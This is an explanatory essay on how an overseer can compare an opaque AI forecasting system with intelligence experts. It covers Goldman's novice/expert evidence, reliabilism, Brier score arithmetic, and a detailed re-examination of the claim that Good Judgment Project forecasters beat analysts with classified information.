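# Judging whether an AI system outperforms experts whose reasoning cannot be inspected

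## Why is it hard to compare an AI with experts who do not show their reasoning?

When an AI system and an expert institution reach different conclusions, the overseer, meaning the person or body that has to choose which to rely on, often cannot follow the reasoning of either. Suppose an intelligence agency puts the chance of a coup in some country within six months at 70%, and an AI forecasting system, given the same question on the same morning, puts it at 20%. A government might pull its embassy staff out at 70%, but would probably leave them in place at 20%. The overseer has both numbers and no way to check how either source arrived at its own.

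On the agency's side the obstacle is partly secrecy. The 70% may rest on an informant or an intercepted call that few people have clearance to know about. But some of the reasoning would stay hidden even if the agency opened every file, because experienced analysts lean on judgement that they have never written down and perhaps could not. With the AI system nobody need be hiding anything. Its developer could hand over every number in the trained network, billions of them, and the overseer would be no wiser. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, separate two ways of failing to follow a computation: a person may lack access to the steps, or may have access and still be unable to survey them, that is, to check them all in the time a human being has. Secrecy is mostly a failure of access, and a neural network mostly defeats the attempt to survey it. The overseer ends up in the same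 place with both, facing an opaque source: one whose conclusions anyone can see and whose reasoning or evidence the overseer cannot check. (Many AI systems will also write out reasons on request. Whether those are the reasons that produced the number is a separate problem, and not a small one.)

Doctors already face a milder form of this problem. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes a specialist who chooses one treatment when a medical neural network recommends another. The specialist cannot question the network as they would a colleague, and it is unclear how much the disagreement should reduce the specialist's confidence. Philosophers call this the reconciliation problem. It is milder than the overseer's problem because the specialist knows their own reasoning, whereas the overseer has no such direct knowledge of either side's.

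### What a layperson can go on

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts* (2001) how a novice with no usable opinions on a subject could be justified in trusting one expert over another. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third-party appraisals (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and past track records. Some of these remain much more useful than others when the experts' reasoning is hidden.

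When experts do not show their reasoning, the first evidence a novice loses is their arguments. Goldman thinks a novice can seldom judge an expert's premises directly, even when the arguments are public, but can sometimes judge how well the expert argues. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, that is some sign of who knows more, though Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. A novice cannot make this comparison when the AI and the expert each give only a percentage, because there is no exchange to watch.

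The overseer can still check the credentials of the agency's analysts, such as their degrees and the years they have spent on the country in question. Goldman treats credentials as a kind of indirect agreement, since the people who certify a trainee confirm mastery of the methods and beliefs that they themselves regard as fundamental. Credentials therefore show the overseer that the analysts know what their profession knows, but not whether the profession can foresee coups. The closest equivalent for an AI system is a set of benchmark results, mostly on other tasks.

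Interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. An overseer can also consider the interests behind the coup forecasts. An agency may face an inquiry if it misses a coup but not if it warns of one that never comes, so the overseer might suspect that its 70% is too high. A company that sells forecasts wants to look accurate. These interests may suggest which way a forecast is biased, but not by how much, so nobody can use the agency's reason to over-warn to correct its 70% to a specific figure such as 55%.

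Agreement looks more promising than it is. Suppose three more agencies also say 70%, or five more AI models come out near 20%. Goldman's view is that such numbers add weight only so far as the sources reached their views at least partly independently, and there is a short proof. Let H be the claim that the coup will happen. Learning that expert X believes H should move the overseer by the likelihood ratio

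P(X believes H, given that H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, given that H is false).

When a second expert, Y, also believes H, the overseer should multiply that ratio by another:

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

If Y is a disciple who repeats whatever X says, the numerator and denominator of the second fraction both equal 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Y also adds nothing if he follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as he is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Suppose X believes claims of this kind four times as often when they are true as when they are false. If the overseer starts at even odds, X's belief in a claim raises the overseer's confidence to 80%. Agreement from a second expert who is equally good and fully independent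 raises it to 94%, while agreement from a non-discriminating reflector leaves it at 80%.

In *When experts disagree*, David Coady replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. There is room to object, because the fractions depend on fixing X's reliability in advance. If Y is shrewd and chose to follow X out of many people, that choice is slight evidence about X's reliability. This does not help much with the coup, because four agencies may all be relying on a single informant, and AI models learn from heavily overlapping text and may read the same news that day. The overseer cannot see how the sources came to agree, but would need to know this before counting how many agree.

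A novice who cannot inspect an expert's reasoning can still check the expert's track record, meaning their scored past forecasts on questions fixed in advance. Goldman suggests that this may be the best evidence a novice has. His solution to the puzzle of how someone ignorant of a subject could mark an expert's answers is to wait until the answers become easy to check. In 2000, an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone in the street there on that day will be able to look up and see. A person who keeps getting such questions right ahead of time must have some information or method that others lack, and the novice can conclude this without learning what it is.

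Goldman acknowledges that the record is often missing. A juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often two rival witnesses have been right. Goldman's best examples are successes that nobody achieves by guessing, such as picking the right drug out of tens of thousands or landing a spacecraft on the moon. The overseer instead has to judge answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a coup will happen, and coin flips would get about half of these right. So the record has to be long and include how confident the forecaster was. It should also be complete to avoid selection effects, which are distortions that arise when someone chooses which cases to show for a reason connected with the result, as when a vendor publishes only the one month in which its system did well.

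*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is pessimistic about whether this way of choosing between experts reliably moves people from doubt or unjustified belief to a better justified judgement. The worry seems strongest when a novice has to interpret a debate or guess at an expert's motives. A scored track record is easier for a novice to use, though someone still has to do the scoring.

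### Trusting a process for its record

Goldman supplied a theory for this in 1979, called process reliabilism. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain how the process works. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. If the machine makes a good cup today and remains available, the next cup will probably be good too, and one doesn't have to take the machine apart to expect this. A good cup that a bad machine made by luck gives no such assurance.

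Durán and Formanek applied the idea to computer simulations and called it computational reliabilism. On their view, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning it yields trustworthy results most of the time. They name four sources of support for a claim of reliability. The first is verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. The second is robustness analysis, which looks at whether differently built models give the same result. The third is a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and the fourth is expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak by itself. Unlike Goldman, they also ask for reasons to think that the checks are themselves reliable, and they admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

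*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends the theory to machine learning, but the basic idea also applies to an agency. An agency takes in information and produces conclusions, and an overseer can ask how often those conclusions have been right. The AI and the agency can be compared, even though their internal workings have nothing in common, because both make forecasts that can later be checked against what happens.

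The main objection to relying on a track record is that it covers only cases like those already scored. Durán and Formanek concede part of this when they mention the danger of applying a method that succeeded in one domain to a completely different one. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, gives an example in which the problem goes unnoticed. A hospital trains a model to detect Covid-19 from chest x-rays, using one public collection for images of healthy patients and another for images of infected patients. The model does excellently in testing, partly because it has learned differences between the two collections, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders, but it does worse on x-rays from elsewhere.

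Vandenburgh adds a simpler trap. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that hardly ever reports it will be right about 98% of the time, even if its output has little or nothing to do with who is ill. The 2% is a base rate, which is how often something happens in a class of similar cases. Coups are rare as well. A system that answered 3% to every question about them could build up a handsome record, right up to the year in which it mattered. (Base rates also apply one level up: among past cases in which a newcomer challenged established experts, how often did the newcomer prove better?)

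But it is often unclear which cases count as similar. Conee and Feldman, in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, raise this problem for reliabilism in general. Any belief comes from a process that belongs to many types at once, these types differ in reliability, and it is easy to pick whichever type gives the verdict one already favoured. Hatherley argues that in medicine, a comparison of doctors with a machine can have one result across the whole population and another in a particular community or for a particular disease, and there may be no obvious reason to value one level above the rest. In the coup case, the AI might be more reliable on political questions taken together while the agency is more reliable on coups in that region. The narrower class looks more relevant, but it may contain only four past cases.

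A track record also applies only to the system that produced it. Hatherley points out that an updated model can return a different diagnosis for identical inputs, and that the latest version is not guaranteed to be more correct. Agencies change too, as analysts leave and informants stop providing information.

Durán goes further, arguing that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record". Durán's example is a neural network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, built in 2016 to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It was right about 95% of the time. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as a sign that the first result was not due to overfitting. Durán argues that they still had no justification for believing anyone a criminal from a photograph of their face, since criminality depends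 on law and social circumstances that the network did not take into account. This objection is weaker against forecasts, because whether a coup took place, given a clear definition, does not depend in the same way on how somebody labelled the data. But Durán also requires that a process tend to give true results across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet. That requirement does apply to forecasts, and a track record is evidence that a process meets it, though the record can mislead.

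### Scoring forecasts from scratch

A forecasting record is only worth comparing if its forecasts could have turned out wrong. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, note that "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 10% to 90%, and that forecasters who seem to have been wrong can always say that the event almost happened or will still happen. Requiring a numerical probability and a deadline rules out most of these defenses. The probabilities are usually scored with the Brier score, which Brier (1950) introduced in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* for weather forecasts, after more than half a century of argument about how to verify them.

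To compute it for a yes/no question, write the forecast as a number between 0 and 1, write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square the difference. Then average over all the questions. Lower is better. Here are three forecasts from one imaginary forecaster:

| Forecast | Outcome | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | happened | (0.7 − 1)² | 0.09 |
| 20% | did not happen | (0.2 − 0)² | 0.04 |
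| 90% | did not happen | (0.9 − 0)² | 0.81 |

The forecaster's average is 0.31, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. They leaned the right way on two questions out of three, but squaring the errors heavily penalizes a confident miss.

If the coup happens, the agency scores 0.09 and the AI 0.64. If it doesn't, the agency scores 0.49 and the AI 0.04. Either result would be weak evidence of who forecasts better. Even if 70% were exactly the right probability, there would be no coup three times in ten, and the worse forecast would then get the better score. Luck can also last beyond a single question. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), which is about tournaments for forecasting football matches, reports that its author won the first tournament, in 2010, with back-of-the-envelope estimates and did much worse once rivals began using data from the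 football authorities.

The Brier score has a property that cruder measures lack. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Say that a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports r. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster cannot change the last term, and the squared term is smallest, at zero, when r equals p. For a forecaster who believes the probability is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting 50% gives 0.25 and reporting 100% gives 0.30, where lower is better. If forecasts were instead scored by their plain distance from the outcome, the honest 70% would have an expected penalty of 0.42 and the exaggerated 100% only 0.30, so forecasters would have an incentive to exaggerate. However, a proper scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy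 only for the expected score, and a contest that rewards only its winner can still make a gamble worthwhile.

A single average also runs together two different skills. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is the habit of giving higher probabilities to the things that happen than to the things that don't. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, set out the standard way to split the score:

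Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination.

Uncertainty here is a property of the questions, and equals the score a forecaster would get by always answering the base rate. Suppose there are 200 yes/no questions and 60 of the events happen, a base rate of 30%. Ana answers 30% to every question. Ben answers 90% to 50 questions, of which 45 happen, and 10% to the other 150, of which 15 happen. Cal sorts the questions as Ben does but answers 70% instead of 90%, and 30% instead of 10%.

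| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 0.21 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Cal | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

Ana is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are of no use to anyone who already knows the base rate, and recalibrating them would not help. Cal's forecasts are much more valuable despite being miscalibrated, because an overseer who has seen enough of Cal's record can learn to read 70% as 90%. Given a long enough record, an overseer can correct an opaque source's calibration in this way without understanding how the source works.

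Two versions of the Brier score are in use. The version above uses only the probability of the event and runs from 0 to 1. The other adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, including "no", and runs from 0 to 2. A 70% forecast of something that happens scores 0.09 on the first and (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18 on the second. For yes/no questions the second score is always double the first, so answering 50% every time scores 0.25 on the first and 0.5 on the second. The second version is the natural one for a question with three possible answers, such as win, draw or lose, and a forecaster who gives each answer a third scores 0.67 whatever happens.

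Published accounts do not always make clear which version of the Brier score they mean, even for the same contest. In 2011 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began a forecasting tournament, and researchers later compared amateurs from it with professional analysts. Tetlock and colleagues describe the tournament's score as the squared deviation between the forecast and the outcome, which sounds like the 0 to 1 version. But the formula that Merkle and Hartman give for the tournament sums over all the answer options, which makes it the 0 to 2 version. A reader who misses this can get a ranking backwards, because on the same set of yes/no questions, 0.25 on the 0 to 2 scale is better than 0.15 on the 0 to 1 scale.

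## Did amateur forecasters beat analysts who had secret information?

The best-known story of outsiders beating an expert institution whose evidence they could not see comes from the tournament that IARPA began in 2011. In the usual version, which is close to what happened, amateurs using Google forecast world events about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read secret intercepts. But the contest was between two ways of combining many people's forecasts, and nobody compared individual amateurs with individual analysts. That difference matters if the tournament is cited as a precedent for trusting a newcomer over an agency.

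### The tournament and the classified market

IARPA's tournament, Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), ran until 2015 in four seasons of about nine months each. Five teams of researchers competed to find the best way to elicit and combine forecasts. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, gives the typical example of whether a violent incident in the South China Sea in 2013 would kill at least one person. Most questions concerned events between a month and a year away. The organisers tried to pick questions with reasonable answers between 10% and 90%, which kept out those on which a forecaster could do well by always answering 3%.

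The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Its thousands of volunteers were amateurs in that forecasting was not their job, but they were educated and trained. According to *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024), they needed at least a bachelor's degree, took about two hours of psychometric and political knowledge tests, and completed about an hour of online training. Anyone who made at least 25 forecasts in a season got a gift certificate, worth $150 in the first season and $250 later. Accuracy earned forecasters a place on a leaderboard but no extra money. The project invited the top 2% in each group to become "superforecasters", who mostly worked together in elite teams the following season.

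The project scored forecasts every day that a question was open, using the 0 to 2 version of the Brier score. If a forecaster didn't update an estimate, it was scored again the next day. The project averaged the daily scores for each question and then across questions, so forecasters scored better if they reached the right answer early. A forecaster who skipped a question received the group's average score for it, which removed most of the advantage of answering only the easy ones. The four seasons produced 85, 114, 147 and 136 resolved questions.

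The project won by a wide margin. According to Tetlock's figures, quoted by Kokotajlo, it beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and beat rival university teams by 30% to 70%. *HFC Proposers' Day*, a set of IARPA slides (Goldstein 2016), put its margin over benchmark methods at more than 50%. IARPA stopped funding the other university teams after two years (Luckbox, *The Superforecasters*).

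The intelligence agencies also had their own crowd of forecasters, in the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM), which ran on a classified network from about 2010. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) describes its history. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Suppose a contract pays $1 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by some date. If it trades at $0.60, the price implies a chance of about 60%. The ICPM used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. It collected an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, and these forecasts were more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports.

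Those 4,300 people were not a representative sample of analysts. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, a commentary on the market's accuracy, points out that they chose to take part, and that such a market may attract analysts who like forecasting with numbers and are better at it. On the other hand, trading was a side activity for them. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals, one of whom had assumed the traders were bored colleagues without an actual job. Another estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence estimates had ever cited the market. Funding ran out in 2020. Most interviewees blamed a lack of professional incentives (60%) or decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities (56%). Only two mentioned that the market gave a number without reasons.

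### How the 30% claim spread

Much of what the public knows about the contest between the two crowds comes from *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), and from the long argument in the comments beneath it. (Two of those names are forum handles; Arb is Arb Research, a consultancy.)

The claim dates back to at least November 1, 2013, when the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius, citing a participant in the project, wrote that its top forecasters had "performed about 30 percent better" than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a 2021 white paper on government forecasting, said in a comment on Arb's review that someone had leaked the results to Ignatius and that the intelligence agencies never denied the claim.

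In April 2014 National Public Radio ran a story about Elaine Rich, a pharmacist who had become one of the project's best forecasters using little more than Google searches. The Washington Times (2014) repeated the story, reporting that the top 1% of forecasters were 30% more accurate than "those with classified information". It left out Ignatius's qualification that the comparison was with the average for analysts. The publicity also brought in recruits, including Campbell (2015), who describes in *What I’ve Learned from the Good Judgment Project* first hearing of the project from the radio story and joining for its fourth season.

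Tetlock sometimes worded the claim more carefully. In a remark that Kokotajlo quotes, he says that the project beat "a prediction market inside the intelligence community" by 25 or 30 percent. Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project, had a web page whose heading described a comparison of superforecasters with the ICPM. But the looser claim, that the forecasters beat intelligence analysts, also appears in academic papers. In 2017 Mellers and colleagues wrote that superforecasters had outperformed US intelligence analysts by roughly 30% on the same questions. As late as 2024 Atanasov and colleagues, who include Mellers and Tetlock, wrote that elite forecasters in teams had been more accurate than analysts with classified information.

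All three cite the same evidence, an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, Rachel Hartman, Ethan Comstock and Thamar Baumgarten. It cannot have been Ignatius's source. Its questions ran from August 1, 2013 to May 9, 2014, and fewer than 20% of them had closed when his column appeared, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who replied to Arb on behalf of Good Judgment. They suggest that Ignatius may have seen results from the previous season, but they don't know. The 30% figure therefore has no published source, and the paper people cite for it is about something slightly different.

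### What Goldstein and colleagues compared

Goldstein was a manager at IARPA and, according to his IARPA biography (2019), co-managed the intelligence community's prediction market. This makes it harder to dismiss the result as self-promotion by outsiders, though IARPA had paid for both sides of the comparison and had reason to want its tournament to succeed.

In the third season, the ICPM carried 139 of the questions that the project's volunteers were answering. Goldstein and colleagues scored both on those questions. The ICPM's average score was about 0.23, and the project's best method averaged about 0.15, which was 34.7% lower.

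That percentage is a ratio of squared errors, and it sounds larger than the difference a decision-maker would notice. Goldstein's IARPA slides translate a score of about 0.15 into an average probability of about 72% for events that happen and 28% for events that don't, which is correct only if scores run from 0 to 2. By the same arithmetic, the agencies' market's score of 0.23 is equivalent to always giving 66% to the correct answer. That is much better than the 0.5 a forecaster would score by always answering 50%.

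Luck does not explain the 0.08 gap very well. When Atanasov and colleagues compared the project's own groups on 136 questions the following season, the standard error of the differences was about 0.01. The more serious problem is what the two numbers represent.

The 0.15 is the score of a formula, All Surveys Logit, that drew on the project's "survey" forecasters, who stated probabilities directly instead of trading. They included thousands of ordinary forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters. The 0.23 is the score of a market price. The comparison includes no individual superforecaster's or analyst's score, so it cannot show how Elaine Rich would have done against the CIA's specialist on Venezuela.

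Arb was trying to correct the myth, but its review originally repeated part of it, saying that superforecasters had outperformed the intelligence community, though it questioned the reasons. A commenter, Tim Oliver, objected that the winning formula had used mostly ordinary forecasters. Misha Yagudin, one of the reviewers, replied by citing the 2017 paper by Mellers and colleagues, which seemed a good authority on the project's own work. Oliver said that the sentence was an error. Arb then wrote to Good Judgment, whose representative confirmed that Goldstein and colleagues had not tested a pool of superforecasters alone. Arb changed "superforecasters" to "the Good Judgment Project's best-performing aggregation method". Good Judgment admitted that imprecise language on its website had added to the confusion.

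### How the winning formula worked

All Surveys Logit is a way of running a prediction poll, which asks people for probabilities and combines their answers by formula. Arb quotes Goldstein and colleagues' description of it, and Atanasov and colleagues give the settings the project used for closely related formulas a season later. The formula has four steps.

1. Keep the recent forecasts and drop the stale ones. For ordinary teams in the fourth season, the project kept the most recent 20%.
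2. Give each forecaster a weight, based on past accuracy, expertise and test results. In the fourth season past accuracy dominated, and the most accurate member of the ordinary teams counted for about 16 times as much as the median member.
3. Convert each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and take the weighted average.
4. Multiply the average by a number a that is greater than 1, and convert back to a probability. This step is called extremizing, because it pushes the answer away from 50% and towards 0% or 100%.

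Suppose three equally weighted forecasters all say 70%. The log-odds of 70% are ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, and so is the average of the three. With a = 2 this becomes 1.69, which converts back to about 84%. The last step can also be written directly in probabilities:

p̂ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ) = 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.84.

If three people all forecast 70%, whether the combined forecast should be higher depends on how far their evidence overlaps, as with Goldman's agreeing experts. If all three read the same news story, it should stay at 70%. If they each started at even odds and then found an independent clue, the three clues together multiply the odds by (7/3)³, which gives about 93%. Real crowds fall somewhere in between. The project could not see what its forecasters had read, so it chose the value of a that would have given the best scores in earlier seasons. For ordinary teams in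 the fourth season, that value was 1.5, which would turn 70% into 78%.

Extremizing helps if the crowd is underconfident enough. Raising a forecast from 70% to 84% earns a better score when the event happens and a larger penalty when it doesn't. In this example, extremizing improves the average score if events the crowd puts at 70% happen more than about 77% of the time.

The steps matter more when forecasters disagree. Say one forecaster with an excellent record answers 85% and has a weight of 4, while two with middling records each answer 60% and have a weight of 1. A plain average gives 68%. The weighted average of the log-odds gives 78%, and extremizing with a = 1.5 raises it to 87%.

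The ICPM had no such formula. According to Arb it used the logarithmic market scoring rule, a design by the economist Robin Hanson in which traders deal with a piece of software that always quotes a price. The project used the same rule in some of its own markets. For a yes/no question the price of a "yes" share, on a scale from $0 to $100, is

price = 100 × e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)),

where y and n are the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares that people have bought so far, and b sets how hard it is to move the price. With the project's setting of b = 250, someone who buys 100 "yes" shares in a new market moves the price from $50 to just under $60.

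This design keeps a market going when there are few traders, but the price stays wherever the last trader left it. If an important cable arrives on Tuesday and no trader who has read it logs in until Friday, the market's forecast is three days out of date. Good traders gain influence only slowly, by winning points, and nothing extremizes the result. Ruhl's white paper argued that markets are especially hard to run on classified networks because so few people can take part. Mellers and Tetlock wrote in 2019 that even outside classified networks, they had gradually improved their polls but found it "stubbornly hard to improve prediction markets".

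### What explains the gap?

Newspapers never mentioned the most informative result in the paper by Goldstein and colleagues, which concerns a prediction market that the project also ran for its volunteers. Arb reports that this market did about as well as the ICPM. The plain average of the project's survey forecasts did notably worse than the ICPM. So the outsiders' lead disappeared when they and the analysts used roughly the same forecasting method.

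Arb concludes that the 34.7% was partly due to a better method of aggregation (combining many forecasts into one). In the comments, Yagudin guessed that the same formula would have improved the analysts' forecasts "quite dramatically" and narrowed the gap. That is plausible, but the project's other results suggest that replacing a market with a poll would not have been enough by itself.

Atanasov and colleagues provide the best evidence on this. In the fourth season the project had enough superforecasters to put some in a market and some in polls, with ordinary forecasters in a market and polls of their own. These are the scores on 136 questions, with the full formula applied to the polls:

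| | Market | Team polls |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.203 (430 people) |
| Superforecasters | 0.173 (122 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

Superforecasters scored about 21% better than ordinary forecasters, even though their groups were less than a third of the size. Polls scored 6% to 10% better than markets, but this difference was not statistically significant. An unweighted average of the superforecasters' answers beat the full formula applied to ordinary forecasters' answers by 15%. The superforecasters were not randomly assigned to the two systems, which weakens the comparison between their market and their polls but hardly affects the much larger difference between superforecasters and ordinary forecasters.

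Nearly all of the elite polls' advantage came from discrimination, the ability to distinguish events that will happen from those that won't. The elite polls scored 0.44 on discrimination and the ordinary polls 0.37, while their miscalibration was almost identical, at 0.009 and 0.008. Extremizing can correct a crowd's underconfidence, but it can't improve the crowd's discrimination.

An experiment from the third season, the one that Goldstein and colleagues studied, supports the same conclusion. The project asked 535 of its market traders to state a probability each time they placed an order, so that it could compare the market price with a poll of the same people. On 113 yes/no questions, the price scored 0.227 and a plain average of the stated probabilities scored 0.283. Keeping only the most recent fifth of the probabilities lowered the poll's score to 0.249, then weighting by past accuracy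 lowered it to 0.217 and extremizing to 0.210. Most of the formula's improvement only brought the poll level with the market, and its final lead over the price was small enough to be chance.

The question sets differ, so these numbers are only roughly comparable with the 0.15 and 0.23. But if the formula improves the score of a group of market traders only from 0.227 to 0.210, something else must explain most of the remaining gap to 0.15. The most likely explanation is the much larger pool of survey forecasters, some of them superforecasters, from which the formula could pick out the people with the best records. "Better people" and "better aggregation" are then largely the same explanation, because the weights are a way of finding the better people. An agency could do this too, but it would have to score its analysts individually and give a junior analyst with a good record more weight than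 a senior one. Some of the officials whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed thought that middle managers would dread that.

Tetlock's remark about the 25 or 30 percent fits this reading. He added in the same sentence that the superforecasters were beating the project's own market by about the same margin, and in the table above, the elite polls beat the ordinary market by 27%. On this evidence, the ICPM looks like an ordinary prediction market whose traders had security clearances.

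Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler combine two results to try to defend a claim about superforecasters. In the third season, All Surveys Logit beat the ICPM by 34.7%. In the fourth, Good Judgment's chief data scientist compared the same formula with the superforecasters' market and found no statistically significant difference. They call this the closest possible comparison between a superforecaster market and the ICPM with the available data. It is reasonable evidence that superforecasters would have beaten the ICPM. It doesn't show by how much, because the questions changed between the two seasons, and the fourth-season comparison used too few questions to rule out a modest difference between the formula and the superforecasters' market.

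Pay may have kept people logging in, but it cannot be the main reason the formula won. The project's volunteers received gift certificates while the ICPM's traders played for points, and Goldstein and colleagues listed this difference among the possible reasons for the gap. But the volunteers in the project's market were eligible for the same certificates as those in its polls, and they did only "about as well" as the analysts.

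The scoring itself may have helped the project somewhat. Each question's score was an average over the days it was open, and Arb notes that this stops the Brier score from being proper when a question can close early. Imagine a question that asks whether a parliament will ratify a treaty within 100 days. A vote on day 10 has a 20% chance of success, and if it fails there will be no other. Success closes the question at once, so the first ten days make up the whole score. After a failure the question stays open until day 100, the forecaster can safely answer 0% from then on, and the first ten days make up only a tenth of the score. Someone who answers r until the vote therefore has an expected score, on the 0 to 1 scale, of

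0.2(1 − r)² + 0.8 × 0.1 × r².

The honest answer of 20% gives 0.13. The best answer is 71%, which gives 0.06.

The project's survey forecasters competed on this score and so had a reason to exaggerate, while traders in both markets did not. Probably few volunteers realised this, but anyone who overstated such probabilities would have received more weight, whatever their reason. The effect was probably not overwhelming, because the plain average of forecasts from people with the same incentive still scored worse than the ICPM.

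Goldstein and colleagues chose All Surveys Logit from the project's about twenty methods because it was the most accurate once the results were in. The best of twenty will usually look better than it really is. They replied that several other methods came within 2% of it, which is good evidence that they hadn't just found one lucky formula. It is weaker evidence against luck in general, since the methods used many of the same forecasters on the same questions and would tend to benefit from the same luck. The fourth season provides better evidence, because the project's elite polls scored 0.156 on new questions.

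### What the contest says about secrets

None of this explains why the analysts, with their secret information, did not clearly outperform the outsiders' market. Ignatius's source had boldly concluded that access to highly classified signals intelligence doesn't necessarily make forecasts more accurate. Ruhl offers two reasons for caution about this conclusion.

The ICPM may not have measured expertise at all. Intelligence analysts specialise, but the tournament's questions covered the whole world, so an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. Traders chose their own questions, so perhaps they kept to what they knew, but they may instead have treated the market as a game or as professional development. The public data don't show which. If many of them traded outside their field, the secret files they knew best had little to do with the questions they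 were answering.

The other is the secrecy heuristic, which Travers and colleagues describe in a paper of that name. Their experiments suggest that people give information more weight, and judge it to be of higher quality, when they believe it is secret. An analyst who should raise a forecast from 40% to 45% in response to an intercepted call may raise it to 70% because the page is stamped secret. Ruhl thinks that comparisons between analysts and superforecasters may reveal more about this bias than about who forecasts better.

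The contest did not test whether the secret information was valuable. The ICPM, the analysts' market, roughly tied with the outsiders' market. This would happen if the secrets were worth little on these questions, but also if they were worth a good deal and the analysts lost the advantage by overrating them. Separating these explanations would require giving the secret material to a random subset of analysts and scoring them against the rest. Goldstein and colleagues had only two crowds that had already made their forecasts, and these differed in their access, members, pay and reasons for taking part.

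The choice of questions also limits the result. IARPA could ask only questions it was willing to show to thousands of volunteers without clearances, which excluded much of an intelligence agency's work. Good Judgment's chief executive, Warren Hatch, acknowledged to Popular Science, for *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*, that the company's forecasts add little where there isn't much public information, as when governments make political decisions based on classified data.

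## How accurate are intelligence agencies' own reports?

Presidents and ministers mostly read reports rather than the ICPM's prices. Analysts draft these reports, argue over them and clear them with colleagues in other agencies. An overseer who wants to know whether an outsider forecasts better than an agency needs accuracy scores for those reports, but hardly any agency keeps them.

### Why nobody keeps score

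A Brier score needs a probability and a definite outcome, and many intelligence forecasts have neither. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) cite a forecast by Stratfor, a private intelligence company, that an Iranian ayatollah had a "fair chance" of joining a clerical assembly. That might mean 20%, 50% or 80%. Even "likely" was read in earlier research as anything from 30% to 80%. Stratfor's analysts also thought Iran would probably back down ("backing down" was their phrase) over its nuclear programme. If the dispute ended in a settlement that both sides called a victory, it would be unclear whether that forecast had come true.

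Many analysts would rather not have their accuracy measured. In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010) list the objections they heard when they proposed doing so. Some analysts called forecasting a fool's errand, and others said that a good analysis can still end in a wrong forecast. The objection that a warning can prevent the event it predicts is harder to answer. For example, if an agency forecasts a 70% chance of a coup, the government may reinforce the palace guard and deter the plotters, which makes the forecast look wrong. Lehner and his colleagues reply that this is a reason to collect data, because one could then score the forecasts that led somebody to act separately from those that didn't.

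Without scores, analysts have to rely on memory, and people misremember their forecasts in their own favour. In Tetlock's earlier studies, political experts remembered their probabilities as 10 to 15 points closer to what happened than they had been. Vague words may make this worse, because an analyst who wrote that something "may occur" can sincerely remember having meant "probably" or "probably not", depending on the outcome.

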